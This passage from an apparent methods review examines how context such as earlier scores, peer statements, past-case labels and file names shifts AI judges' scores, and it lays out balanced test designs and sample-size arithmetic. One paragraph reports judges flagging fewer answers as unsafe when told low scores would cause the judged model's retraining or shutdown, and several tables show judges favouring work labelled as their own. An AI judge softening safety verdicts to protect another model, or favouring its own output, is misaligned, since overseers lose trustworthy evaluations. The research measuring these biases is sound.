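| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

Scores fell for seven of the eight models, and only Llama-3.1-8B's interval includes zero. But the earlier scores averaged about 2, while work of this quality typically scores between 3 and 5. Almost every earlier score therefore served as a low context, so the experiment can estimate L but not H.

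A ceiling may have made some of the falls larger, but it does not explain them all. Kapetanovic and colleagues looked separately at 60 combinations of model and task with a baseline between 3.0 and 4.5. Scores fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.227.

#### What the revision label contributed

Kapetanovic and colleagues repeated one creative-writing task with GPT-4.1. The mean score was 5.00 with no information about earlier attempts, 4.80 when the prompt called the answer a revision, and 4.36 when it also gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The revision label alone accounts for almost a third of the drop. The baseline was already at the top of the scale, so no context could have raised the score on this task.

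The label made no such difference in a test on real data from a company that screens marketing messages. Each message belonged to one of three classes: compliant, drifting or prohibited. GPT-4.1 reassessed 222 messages that an older model had misclassified. It corrected 21.6% of them with no added information, 23.0% when the prompt called the task a revision, and 11.3% when it also included the older model's wrong verdict.

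Another part of that test could be used to look for inflation, but this was overlooked. The researchers took 219 messages that the older model had classified correctly and put a randomly chosen wrong class in the prompt. GPT-4.1's agreement with the wrong class rose from 11.4% to 18.7%. One hundred of these messages were prohibited, so any wrong class for them was more lenient than the right one. Separating the messages by whether the wrong class was harsher or more lenient would show whether the judge also follows lenient verdicts.

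#### Whether the size of the earlier score mattered

In the creative-writing task, Kapetanovic and colleagues found that the value of the earlier score had almost no effect on the judge's score, whereas a judge drawn toward the earlier score should score lower after a 1 than after a 3.9. The probability that the score began with "4" rose from 0.07 at baseline to 1.00 with an earlier score, whether that score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. They describe this as a threshold-like response, in which the presence of the added information matters but the number does not.

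That measure covers only the first digit of each score. The mean score of 4.36 shows that GPT-4.1 was using decimals, so its scores could have moved between 4.0 and 4.9 without changing the probability of a "4".

The result was different for a summarization task with the same judge. Each additional point in the earlier score raised the new score by 0.267 on average. The mean new score was 4.245 with no earlier score and 3.817 with one. If the relationship is linear, the shift disappears at an earlier score of about 4.1, close to the judge's own baseline, as it would if the judge simply moved toward the earlier score. An earlier score of 5 should then raise the new score by about 0.25 points. This is only an extrapolation from one task, but it suggests that the experiment produced only deflation because it used only low earlier scores.

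When Kapetanovic and colleagues warned the judge to disregard the earlier score, the size of that score had almost no effect on the new one (the slope fell to −0.007). The new score was still 0.457 points below the baseline, whose prompt included the same warning. Asking the judge to reason through each criterion raised the slope to 0.506 and the overall fall to 0.633 points. So one added instruction can determine whether the same judge, on the same task, moves its score toward the earlier one or lowers it by about the same amount whatever the earlier score was.

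### What could reconcile the results

In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed only the verdicts on the example cases, a test missing from the study of mostly-yes examples. They asked models to approve or deny refund, warranty and claim requests under a written policy. The prompt included three past cases, each a near copy of the request with a few facts changed so that the policy clearly called for approval or denial. The researchers marked all three as approved, marked all three as denied, or left out the decisions.

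The main model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, judged 65 requests it had found to be close calls. Without past cases, it approved them 51.5% of the time.

| The facts of the past cases call for | Marked "approve" | No decision shown | Marked "deny" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 40.0% | 34.6% | 6.4% |
| Denial | 76.7% | 58.5% | 32.1% |

"Approve" labels raised approval by 5.4 and 18.2 points compared with the same cases without decisions, and "deny" labels lowered it by 28.2 and 26.4. Verdicts in a prompt can therefore inflate or deflate a judge's decisions, and here the deflation was larger. In the top row, approval could have risen by 65 points but fallen by only 35, so the limits of the scale do not explain the larger deflation.

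This does not prove that the mostly-yes result was a quirk of its examples, because the models differ and Yao and colleagues gave all three cases the same label instead of three out of four. Their past cases were also near copies of the request. Switching the labels on those cases from "deny" to "approve" changed approval by 39.6 points. When they used near copies of a different request under the same policy, the switch changed approval by only 6.3 points, which they could not distinguish from zero. The examples in the video study were not near copies of its targets either, which makes it more plausible that the jump in acceptance came from what those examples showed about the standard, and not just from the number of "yes" verdicts.

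The table also shows how two opposing influences can produce a one-sided result. Past cases that deserved approval made the request look worse, while "approve" labels made approval more likely. With accurate labels, DeepSeek approved 40.0% of requests after cases that deserved approval and 32.1% after cases that deserved denial, both below the 51.5% it approved without past cases. A researcher who tested only accurate labels would have found deflation in both conditions, even though "approve" labels inflated approval in both rows of the table.

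The effect also depends on the judge. In the same study, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna followed the labels, but Yao and colleagues detected no pull toward them in Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol. A one-sided shift in a small judge such as Llama-3.1-8B may not appear in a larger one.

Some contexts shift verdicts in the same direction even when they should have opposite effects. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) found that three judges flagged about 3 percentage points fewer answers as unsafe when told that low scores would lead to the judged model's retraining or shutdown. The drop was about the same when the judges were told that high scores would lead to wide deployment, so the shift appears to be common to both contexts.

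Inflation-only and deflation-only results are therefore compatible. S is positive in the experiment with mostly-yes and mostly-no examples (14.0 and 9.5 points on the two datasets, against the balanced baseline) and for all seven surface cues on Llama-3.1-8B. The results differ in C, which depends on the baseline and on anything else the two contexts share.

Much of the remaining asymmetry could arise because the judge's original score is closer to one end of the scale than the other. Suppose a judge gives an answer 4.2 out of 5 on its own and always moves a quarter of the way toward an earlier score, so that its anchoring index is 0.25 in both directions. An earlier score of 1 lowers its score by 0.8 points, but even an earlier score of 5 raises it by only 0.2, so the judge looks four times as easy to deflate as to inflate although it gives high and low earlier scores equal weight.

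Cues without numbers can have unequal effects in the same way. The judge already treats an answer with no note as ordinary, competent work, so a favourable note may add little, while an unfavourable one contradicts that default. If so, the imbalance should shrink or reverse for answers that look weak.

If materials and baselines explain the one-sidedness, reversing the verdicts on the mostly-yes examples should lower acceptance, and an earlier score of 5 should raise the score of an answer worth 3. If either prediction fails on targets near the middle of the scale, the judge itself may be one-sided. The notes about peer opinion are the best candidate so far for a one-sided effect in the judge, since even a 96% approval rate lowered the score. But the presence of the note alone could have caused that drop, and no one has yet measured the effect of a note that gives no result.

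## Opposite shifts that cancel in an average

When Guerra and colleagues showed judges the discussion behind an answer, some judges' ratings rose and others' fell. On one set of questions, these shifts nearly cancelled out when averaged over four judges. Popov found similar cancellation within individual judges, which scored one text higher and another lower in response to the same file name.

### Rating an answer with and without its peers

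Guerra and colleagues took 500 questions each from TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) and ARC-Challenge (difficult science questions). Four small models answered each question in one to three sentences, then answered again after reading statements from six named people. For example, a model answering "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" might read that Julia, James and four others all expect arthritis. The six statements all gave the correct answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or split three and three.

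The peers' statements changed the answers themselves. On TruthfulQA, a text classifier put the average probability that an answer endorsed the wrong claim at 14.2% when the model answered again without seeing statements, 9.0% after it saw statements from correct peers and 32.6% after it saw statements from wrong ones. Answers written after wrong statements may therefore deserve lower ratings. To isolate the statements' effect on the judge, Guerra and colleagues had judges rate the truthfulness of each revised answer twice, on a scale of 1 to 5. In the blind rating the judge saw only the question and the answer, and in the informed rating it also saw the six statements. The four models that wrote the answers also judged them, each giving 36,000 informed ratings per collection. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini also judged some of the TruthfulQA answers.

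The analysis uses an ordered-logistic model, with each answer's position given by:

position = α × (quality − β) + γ × d

α measures how sharply a judge separates good answers from bad ones, and β measures its severity. The last term applies only to informed ratings, where d is +1 if all six peers were correct, 0 if they were split and −1 if all were wrong. A positive γ means the judge gives higher ratings when the peers are correct and lower ratings when they are wrong.

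| Judge | γ, TruthfulQA | γ, MMLU-Pro | γ, ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +0.637 | +0.32 | +0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.008 | +0.26 | +0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.237 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.327 | −0.04 | −0.45 |
| Average of these four | +0.016 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| GPT-4o | −0.096 | | |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.172 | | |

For Mistral on TruthfulQA, correct peers multiply the odds of a rating of 4 or more by about 1.9, and wrong peers divide them by the same amount. Qwen's coefficient on that dataset is indistinguishable from zero. The two GPT judges' coefficients come from separate fits, so comparing their signs with the other judges' is more reliable than comparing their sizes. Every sign stayed the same when the researchers removed ratings of answers from the judge's own model family, so favouritism toward that family doesn't explain the pattern.

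### What the panel average leaves out

Suppose each of the four small judges has a 50% chance of giving a TruthfulQA answer at least a 4 when it sees no peers. Under the fitted model, correct peers change these chances to 65% for Mistral, 50% for Qwen, 44% for Llama and 42% for Gemma, which average 50%. Wrong peers change them to 35%, 50%, 56% and 58% respectively, which also average 50%. A team that looked only at the panel's average would conclude that the discussion made no difference.

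Whether the shifts cancel depends on which judges are on the panel. This matters even to a team that uses a panel to cancel individual quirks and looks only at the average. Without Mistral, the average coefficient on TruthfulQA is −0.19. On ARC-Challenge, the same four judges average +0.13, which looks like a mild pull toward the peers even though Gemma's coefficient is −0.45.

Averaging judges' scores removes the shifts on which they differ but keeps the ones they share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine judges provided about as much independent information as 2.2 judges would. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Guerra and colleagues' four judges differed a great deal even when blind, with agreement of 0.235 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

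Newer judges may react less to what others think. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) had five models from 2026 choose between two answers after adding either a claim that most people preferred the worse answer or the name of a famous model as its author. Neither cue clearly exceeded their threshold of 5 changed verdicts in 100, beyond those that change on a rerun, for any of the models. But they did not test scores for single answers, and a claimed majority gives a judge less information than six statements about the question.

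### A term for seeing any peers

The coding of d builds in an assumption. Correct peers shift the rating by γ, wrong peers shift it by −γ, and split peers don't shift it at all. If correct peers are the high context and wrong peers the low one, then H = γ and L = −γ. The common shift C is zero by construction, and γ estimates the directional shift S. Gemma's −0.33 on TruthfulQA could summarise any of these results, in logits:

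| Common shift | With correct peers | With split peers | With wrong peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.33 | −0.66 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.33 | 0 | +0.33 |
| +0.33 | 0 | +0.33 | +0.66 |

In the top row, the discussion only deflates Gemma's ratings, and in the bottom row it only inflates them. Qwen's near-zero coefficient is just as ambiguous. The discussion may have no effect on Qwen's ratings, or it may lower every one of them by half a logit.

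Leaving a common shift out of the model can also distort its other estimates. The model assigns each answer one quality for both its blind and informed ratings. If judges were more generous whenever peers were visible, the model could account for this only by raising the estimated quality of answers with informed ratings. Those are the answers written after reading peers, so they would look better than they are compared with answers written without reading any.

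The remedy is one more coefficient per judge, δ, for the effect of seeing any peers:

position = α × (quality − β) + δ + γ × d

As before, the new term applies only to informed ratings. Now H = δ + γ and L = δ − γ, so δ is the common shift. The existing data are enough to estimate δ, because every informed rating has a blind rating of the same answer as its baseline. The split discussions provide a check, since their shift should equal δ if they are halfway between the other two kinds. Otherwise, each kind needs its own coefficient.

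Chae and colleagues took a similar step in a study where AI judges rated sets of 20 story ideas from 1 to 7. Labels attributed each set to the judge itself or to another model. Their main coefficient measured the gap between scores under the two labels, so they also compared the scores under each label with the same judge's scores without labels.

| Judge | Labelled its own | Labelled another model's | Gap |
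|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | +0.126 | −0.195 | 0.321 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.019 | −0.340 | 0.321 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.443 | +0.101 | 0.342 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.192 | −0.384 | 0.192 |

The first three judges have almost the same gap, but their scores shifted in different ways. Grok raised scores under one label and lowered them under the other, GPT-5.5 only penalised other models' work, and DeepSeek only rewarded its own (its +0.101 is not distinguishable from zero). Llama marked items down under both labels. Six of the ten judges followed Grok's pattern, so inferring that pattern from the gap alone would have been wrong for the other four.

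Shifts can also go in opposite directions on different criteria. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals rated from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised novelty scores by 0.24 and excitement scores by 0.21 compared with the "other" label, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

### What a negative coefficient could mean

Calling Gemma, Llama and the GPT judges "contrarian" would lump together several different behaviours. The label had already been misleading for one model in Temkit's study of histories.

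Context can shift a judge's rating through contrast: an answer may look worse next to six correct answers and better next to six wrong ones. Correct answers can also expose errors the judge had missed. In that case the original rating was too high, and lowering it makes it more accurate.

A third possible explanation is that judges were instructed to give high scores to answers that avoid asserting a popular misconception. When six people have just asserted the misconception, such an answer may get credit that it didn't get before. Finally, a judge may treat the peers' claim as correct. It would then raise its ratings of answers that agree with the peers and lower its ratings of the rest, and the sign of γ would depend on how many of the answers were right.

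These explanations predict different shifts once the answers are split into correct and wrong ones. The last column assumes the answer makes the same wrong claim as the peers.

| Explanation | Correct answer, correct peers | Wrong answer, correct peers | Correct answer, wrong peers | Wrong answer, wrong peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Down | Down | Up | Up |
| Exposed errors | No change | Down | No change | No change |
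| Credit for avoiding the claim | No change | No change | Up | No change |
| Belief in the peers | Up | Down | Down | Up |

The coefficient pools all four columns. We can use the first column to tell contrast from exposed errors, because correct peers can't reveal a mistake in an answer that has none. If Gemma's ratings of fully correct answers fall when the peers are also correct, the drop is due to contrast. The answers in this test must be fully correct, because peers could still expose an omission in a mostly correct one.

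A second classifier estimated how likely each TruthfulQA answer was to be truthful. The published average was 91% after correct peers, so there were few errors to expose. For exposed errors alone to lower Gemma's ratings by 0.33 logits on average, ratings of the 9% of answers that were untruthful would have to fall by about 3.7 logits, enough to reduce a 90% chance of getting at least a 4 to 19%. Gemma could have missed errors that badly, but contrast could lower the average without such an extreme drop. The coefficient might also reflect the effect of wrong peers more than that of correct ones, which is another reason to estimate the two shifts separately.

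Trust in the peers would explain Mistral's ratings better than Gemma's. Most of the TruthfulQA answers were truthful even after wrong peers (71% by the same classifier), so a judge that trusted the peers would mostly raise its ratings when the peers were correct and lower them when the peers were wrong. Mistral's positive coefficient therefore doesn't show that the peers' quality carried over into its rating of the answer, since Mistral may only have checked whether the answer agreed with the peers.

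Splitting results by correctness has been informative in related experiments. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told judges to grade answers against a reference answer, and sometimes swapped in a wrong reference. On one set of questions with randomly chosen wrong references, GPT-4o followed the instruction in 59% of cases. It rejected 92% of the answers that contradicted the wrong reference, as instructed, but accepted only 27% of those that matched it, whereas GPT-5 accepted 99% of the matching answers. GPT-4o was apparently relying on its own knowledge, so judges may behave differently depending on whether wrong peers can persuade them.

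Lukassen and colleagues mainly tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Adding an invented citation to the worse of two answers raised the median model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, while adding it to the better answer lowered accuracy to 41%. The model marks down whichever answer has the citation, but the average of the two results, 61%, shows only a modest loss of accuracy.

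### Ratings of known answers

For each of the 1,500 questions, Guerra and colleagues also had the four small judges rate two answers of known quality: the correct answer from the question collection and the wrong answer that the peers had been given. The judges rated each answer with and without the correct answer in the prompt.

| Answer | Mean rating without the correct answer | Mean rating with it | Change |
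|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.91 | 4.90 | +0.99 |
| Wrong | 2.32 | 1.60 | −0.72 |

These two shifts also nearly cancel. The average score over all answers rose by only about 0.14 points, although the gap between correct and wrong answers more than doubled, from 1.59 points to 3.30. Here the opposite directions are a sign that the added context helped.

When the judges weren't shown the reference answer, they gave more than a quarter of correct answers a 3 or less. These results support Guerra and colleagues' conclusion that a statistical model can fit smoothly and produce narrow intervals even when the ratings it uses are a weak measure of truth.

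The improvement with the correct answer is less impressive than it looks because the task was easier. For those ratings, the judges received different instructions, which asked how consistent an answer was with the reference. The correct answer was itself the reference, so a judge only had to notice that two texts matched. Guerra and colleagues used these ratings to fix the ends of their quality scale, even though the judges rated the experimental answers without a reference. This mismatch is a reason for caution about the quality estimates, but it matters less for the signs of γ, which come from comparing two ratings of the same answer.

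The judges never rated the known answers with peers visible. Those ratings would fill in the four columns of predictions directly, without a classifier to decide which answers were correct. The known answers would need rewording first, because the peers' statements would otherwise contain them almost word for word.

### One file name, four texts

Popov used four of his own texts: an assignment for a teaching certificate, part of a popular book, an overview of junior chess in Wales and a sample exam answer in economics. Three recent judges each scored every text 152 times under each of six file names, making 10,944 calls in all. They marked the quality of the writing from 0 to 10. Popov reports differences between groups of names, from which we can work out how each kind of name shifted the mean mark compared with the plain "Document.md".

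| Name in the file name | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey | +0.12 | +0.25 | +0.09 |
| Chen | +0.12 | +0.20 | +0.03 |
| The judge's own family | −0.06 | +0.18 | −0.13 |
| Rival AI models (average) | −0.02 | +0.28 | −0.18 |

Compared with a plain file name, Sonnet gave higher marks under every name, whether a person's or an AI model's. Sol and Argon gave higher marks under people's names and lower marks under AI models' names. Without the file name as a baseline, comparing people's names with AI names would have shown almost no difference for Sonnet and missed its inflation of about 0.2 points.

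The averages are small, but they combine much larger shifts on single texts. Two of the comparisons show this best:

| Text | Argon: "Chen" minus "Sergey" | Sonnet: own name minus rivals' names |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Book | −0.35 | −0.56 |
| Chess | +0.01 | −0.49 |
| Exam answer | +0.24 | +0.75 |
| Average | −0.05 | −0.10 |

On average, Argon gave Chen and Sergey nearly the same score. But Chen scored a third of a point lower than Sergey on the book and a quarter of a point higher on the exam answer. With 152 runs per file name, the standard errors for single texts are at most 0.04, so chance variation between runs can't explain these differences.

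The average for Argon has a standard error of 0.016, but this measures only how much the result would vary if Popov reran the same four texts. If the four texts are treated as a sample of all the texts Argon might judge, the standard error is about 0.12, and the average effect on other texts could easily be positive.

Coarse marking may account for some of the variation in the size of the shifts. Sonnet gave the exam answer an average of 3.56 under the plain name and 4.25 under Claude's. Since 3.5 and 4.5 are two of its usual marks, most of its replies may have moved from 3.5 to 4.5. A text further from the boundary between two marks would shift less under the same influence. But coarse marking can't explain why Sonnet's own name, relative to rivals' names, lowered the mark for the book and raised it for the exam answer, so the effect of the name must have depended on the text.

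The effect of a file name may also depend on how the text reaches the judge. When Popov included the file name and text in the prompt, as he normally did, Claude's name raised Sonnet's average score for the exam answer by 0.69. When he supplied the answer through Anthropic's own software instead, the average was almost the same under the plain name (5.57) and Claude's (5.58). When he uploaded actual files, Claude's name lowered the average from 4.77 to 4.49. This exploratory test covered only one text and one model, but it shows that an effect measured in one setting may carry over poorly to another.

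### A persistent part and a part that varies

To measure how much of the bias is stable, Popov divided each file name's effect on each text in two:

effect on this text = average effect over all texts + remainder for this text

The first part is persistent, and the second varies with the text. The persistent share is the first part's variance divided by the sum of both variances. For Sol, the standard deviations were 0.07 and 0.06, so the share is 0.07² ÷ (0.07² + 0.06²), or about 57%.

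| Judge | Standard deviation, persistent | Standard deviation, varying | Persistent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.07 | 0.06 | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 19% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.11 | 0.09 | 62% |

These shares don't show the direction of a shift, so we can't tell from Argon's 62% whether it inflates or deflates marks. A low share doesn't mean a small bias either, since Sonnet has the lowest share and the largest effects.

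Four texts are also very few for this calculation. An average over four texts still contains a quarter of the variance specific to individual texts, and the simple method counts it as persistent. Popov's preregistered method avoids this by multiplying a name's effects on different texts, which cancels out influences specific to one text. It gave 43% for Sol, −7.5% for Sonnet and 50% for Argon. A true share can't be negative, so Sonnet's figure means that the four texts provided no evidence of a persistent part. Even with the simple method, Sonnet's 95% interval ran from 9.5% to 88%.

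Such wide intervals are normal when a variance is estimated from only a few cases. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, used simulated ratings to show how researchers can divide the variance of AI judges' scores. The estimated variance in severity among three judges was 0.077, with an interval from 0.02 to 4.1.

Popov therefore ran a second study with 90 texts, written from 30 briefs by the three AI companies' models. It used eight file names and 12 runs for each combination. The persistent shares were 64% for Sol, 18% for Sonnet and 63% for Argon, and the preregistered method gave shares within about one percentage point of these. Sonnet's interval narrowed to 13–26%. The first study's shares were close to these, although its four texts were too few to establish them. For Sonnet, more than four-fifths of the variance in label effects depends on the text.

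The larger study also found a persistent effect in all three judges, which gave marks 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under AI names than under people's names. On the four human-written texts, Sonnet had given marks about 0.03 points higher under AI names. When most of an effect varies with the text, the average depends heavily on which texts are included.

A fixed correction can remove only the part of a shift that persists across texts. On the four texts, Sonnet scored files with its own name an average of 0.10 points lower than files with a rival's name. Adding 0.10 to offset this would shrink the gap on the book from −0.56 to −0.46 but widen the gap on the exam answer from +0.75 to +0.85.

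Kishore separates influences that shift all scores equally from those that change the order of the items, and the same distinction applies to the effect of the name on a file. If every file in a competition has the same name on it, only the part of the effect that varies from text to text can put the wrong text first, but if the names differ, the constant part can too. Giving every file the same plain name before the judge sees it removes both parts without anyone having to estimate them.

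## Designing a test that separates the directions

Many experiments on AI judges lack a baseline, use contexts of unequal strength, or count different answers in different conditions. A test can avoid all three problems with ordinary calls to the judge. The example judge here scores essays from 1 to 10, but the same steps work for a judge that accepts or rejects items, with its acceptance rate in place of the score.

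### Running the test

1. Collect targets of known quality, such as essays that several teachers have graded independently. Have the judge score each essay a few times on its own, keep those that average between 4 and 7, and set these pilot scores aside.
2. For each target, choose a strong and a weak context essay that score equally far above and below it, say by two points. Match their length and layout, and use several of each kind.
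3. Prepare two baseline prompts, one with no context and one in the same format as the contexts but without a value.
4. Have the judge score every target in every condition, using a new conversation for each call and a random order of conditions.
5. Record the same quantity throughout. If the judge gives verdicts, count approvals in every condition, even after a history of rejections.
6. Calculate H, L, C and S for each target against each baseline, then average them over targets.

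The pilot is necessary because many judges mark generously, which leaves little room for scores to rise. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that good answers nearly always scored high, often above 8 out of 10, and that rejected answers scored only slightly lower. Targets of known quality also show whether the scores track quality. Guerra and colleagues recommend distrusting a scale if the judge can't use it to separate good answers from bad ones.

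A single strong essay may have some peculiarity that shifts scores, so each kind of context needs several examples. In Ahmad and colleagues' study of judges for video questions, the first worked example they drew raised acceptance on NExT-QA by 16.1 points compared with no example, but the average increase over five draws was 5.9 points, which was not significantly different from zero (p = .126). Prompt wording also causes variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends averaging over several wordings that keep the task, criteria and answer format the same.

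Making the calls in random order protects the test against changes in the judge itself. Temkit warns that a company may update a model without changing its name. If all the baseline calls came first, an update halfway through would look like an effect of context.

The results should include the mean score in each condition, so that readers can check the shifts or recalculate them. These invented results are for one judge:

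| Essays | Baseline | After strong essay | After weak essay | H | L | C | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker half | 4.5 | 5.4 | 4.6 | +0.9 | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Stronger half | 6.5 | 6.4 | 5.6 | −0.1 | −0.9 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| All | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.1 | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |

Both the strong and the weak contexts inflate the weaker essays' scores and deflate the stronger ones'. In the bottom row alone, the two contexts seem to have equal and opposite effects, which hides this pattern. Opposite shifts can also cancel across judges, so each judge needs its own table.

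### What each estimate costs

S takes fewer calls to measure than C because it doesn't depend on the baseline. Suppose each condition has n independent scores, which vary around the condition's mean with a standard deviation of σ. The means X (after strong essays), Y (after weak essays) and B (baseline) then each have a variance of σ²/n. When we add or subtract independent means, their variances add up, and halving a number divides its variance by four. So:

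Var(S) = Var((X − Y)/2) = (σ²/n + σ²/n)/4 = σ²/(2n)

Var(C) = Var((X + Y)/2 − B) = σ²/(2n) + σ²/n = 3σ²/(2n)

With equal samples, the variance of C is three times that of S. An unequal split improves C. If the baseline gets a share p of all N calls and the two contexts divide the rest equally, then:

Var(C) = (σ²/N) × (1/p + 1/(1 − p))

This is smallest when p is one half, so half the calls should go to the baseline and a quarter to each context. The best split for estimating H and L separately is slightly different. *Pearls and perils of an implantable defibrillator trial using a common control* gives it as 1:1:1.4 for medical trials in which two treatments share a control group. The 1.4 is the square root of 2, rounded.

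The table shows the variance of each estimate as a multiple of σ²/N.

| Strong : weak : baseline | H or L | C | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 : 1 : 1.4 | 5.8 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| 1 : 1 : 2 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Compared with an equal split, giving half the calls to the baseline makes C more precise without making H or L less precise. S becomes less precise but is still the most precise of the four.

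Suppose σ is 1 point and we want to know C to within 0.1 points, with 95% confidence. The standard error must be at most 0.1/1.96 = 0.051, so the variance must be at most 0.0026. Setting 4/N equal to this gives about 1,540 calls, with 770 for the baseline and 385 for each context. An equal split would need about 1,730. A researcher who wanted only S could omit the baseline and reach the same precision with about 385 calls in total. Halving the margin to 0.05 points would take four times as many calls in each case. Measuring C against a second baseline with equal precision would add 770 calls.

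### More essays or more calls

This calculation assumes that context shifts every essay's score by the same amount. If the shift varies, even an unlimited number of calls on the same few essays can't show what the average would be for other essays. Let τ be the standard deviation of C between essays, and m the number of essays. With half the calls going to the baseline, the variance of the average becomes:

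Var(average C) = τ²/m + 4σ²/N

If τ is 0.5 points, the margin of error with 20 essays can't fall below 0.22 points. The table shows how to reach the target of 0.1 points with more essays.

| Essays | Calls per essay | Total calls |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 388 | 38,800 |
| 200 | 16 | 3,200 |
| 480 | 4 | 1,920 |

Four calls per essay (one with each context and two for the baseline) are therefore enough if there are many essays. Repeated calls are more useful when graded essays are scarce or when the researcher wants to know how each essay's score shifts.

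Having the judge score the same essays in every condition also helps, because differences in essay quality then cancel out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how pairing helps when comparing two models on a test of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, the gap between the models must be at least about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. Pairing the models' results on each problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

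Treating every call as independent evidence makes results look too certain. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models judge each item ten times. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. At the median correlation across all their settings, a standard error that treats the ten verdicts as independent is about 2.7 times too small. These figures are for verdicts, not shifts. Subtracting a baseline removes part of the correlation, but shifts on the same item can still be correlated.

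In Temkit's study, the effect on comment moderation had a p-value below 10⁻⁷ when each combination of item, model and history counted as a separate observation, but the 95% interval ran from −0.23 to +0.01 standard deviations when whole items were resampled. Resampling means drawing items at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, keeping each item's calls together, and recalculating the result many times. If there are only a few context essays, the researcher should resample those too.

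### False patterns from a noisy baseline

H and L share a baseline, and with equal samples the noise in that baseline gives them a correlation of 0.5 across essays, even if context has no effect on any essay. A researcher could easily mistake this correlation for evidence that some essays are generally easy to inflate. Using separate baseline calls for H and L avoids this problem. Even with a shared baseline, the errors in C and S are uncorrelated if both contexts have the same number of calls and equally variable scores.

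Sorting items by their baseline scores creates another false pattern. In *Assessing baseline dependency of anchor-based minimal important change (MIC)*, Terluin, Roos and colleagues (2021) simulated 100,000 patients whose health scores improved by 7.5 points on average, regardless of where they started. When they split the patients at the median measured baseline score, the average improvement was 8.9 points in the lower half and 6.3 in the upper half. Patients whose baseline scores were too low by chance were more likely to be in the lower half, and their next scores tended to be higher even without any extra improvement.

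The same thing can happen when a researcher selects essays for a test. If most essays score about 8, those that average 5 in a short pilot will include some that the judge usually scores higher. Reusing the pilot as the baseline would make their later scores look inflated, so the first step sets the pilot scores aside. Terluin and colleagues recommend sorting by a second, independent baseline measurement. This is easier with a language model than with a patient, because a new conversation contains no trace of the first measurement. Sorting by the teachers' grades also works, because their errors are independent of the judge's.

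### Showing that a shift is negligible

A non-significant fall in scores doesn't show that context has no deflating effect, because the test may have been too small. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends equivalence testing instead. The researcher first decides how large a shift would matter, then checks whether the data rule out shifts of that size in both directions. At the usual 5% significance level, the data rule them out if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within those limits.

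Suppose a shift of less than 0.2 points wouldn't matter, and the measured L is −0.08. If its standard error is 0.10, the 90% interval runs from −0.24 to +0.08, so harmful deflation is still possible. If the standard error is 0.05, the interval runs from −0.16 to about 0, and the researcher can call the shift negligible. Neither result differs significantly from zero, but only the second is evidence that deflation is too small to matter. The limit should depend on how the scores are used, and should be stricter when many essays score near the pass mark.

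To establish that a pair of contexts can only inflate scores, a researcher needs a clearly positive H and an L that is either positive or shown to be negligible. A significant H and a non-significant L aren't enough, because the two shifts may be equal in size. If they have opposite signs, the researcher can compare their sizes by testing C, since H + L = 2C. Ahmad and colleagues concluded that their judge's bias was "inflation-only" from a single set of mostly-no examples per dataset. Even a narrow interval for that set would not show how the judge responds to other sets.

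### Remedies for each direction

The simplest correction is to measure the average shift and subtract it from every score. If strong and weak contexts are equally common, that average is C, so the correction leaves a shift of S after strong essays and −S after weak ones. If a judge has H = 0 and L = −2, C is −1 and the correction adds a point to every score. Essays that follow weak ones are still a point too low, and essays that follow strong ones, which had no shift before, are now a point too high. If H is +1 and L is −1, C is zero and the correction changes nothing.

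A separate correction for each context would fix both averages, but the system would have to know each essay's context, and shifts that vary from essay to essay would remain.

The other remedies change what the judge sees, and researchers have tested only some of them against contexts in both directions.

| Remedy | Tested in both directions? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A new conversation for each item | Yes, against mostly-yes and mostly-no histories | Also removes useful context |
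| Balanced examples or histories | Yes, but with few sets of examples | Can leave a common shift |
| Removing an earlier score | No, the earlier scores were all low | Impossible if the judge needs the score |
| Warning the judge to ignore it | Not for scores; harsh and lenient labels were mixed together | Helped on one task but not another |
| A scored reference example | Good and bad examples, but no measurement of shifts | Little or no gain with repeated calls |
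| A suggested score for the target | Yes | Needs a reliable score to begin with |

#### Fresh conversations and balance

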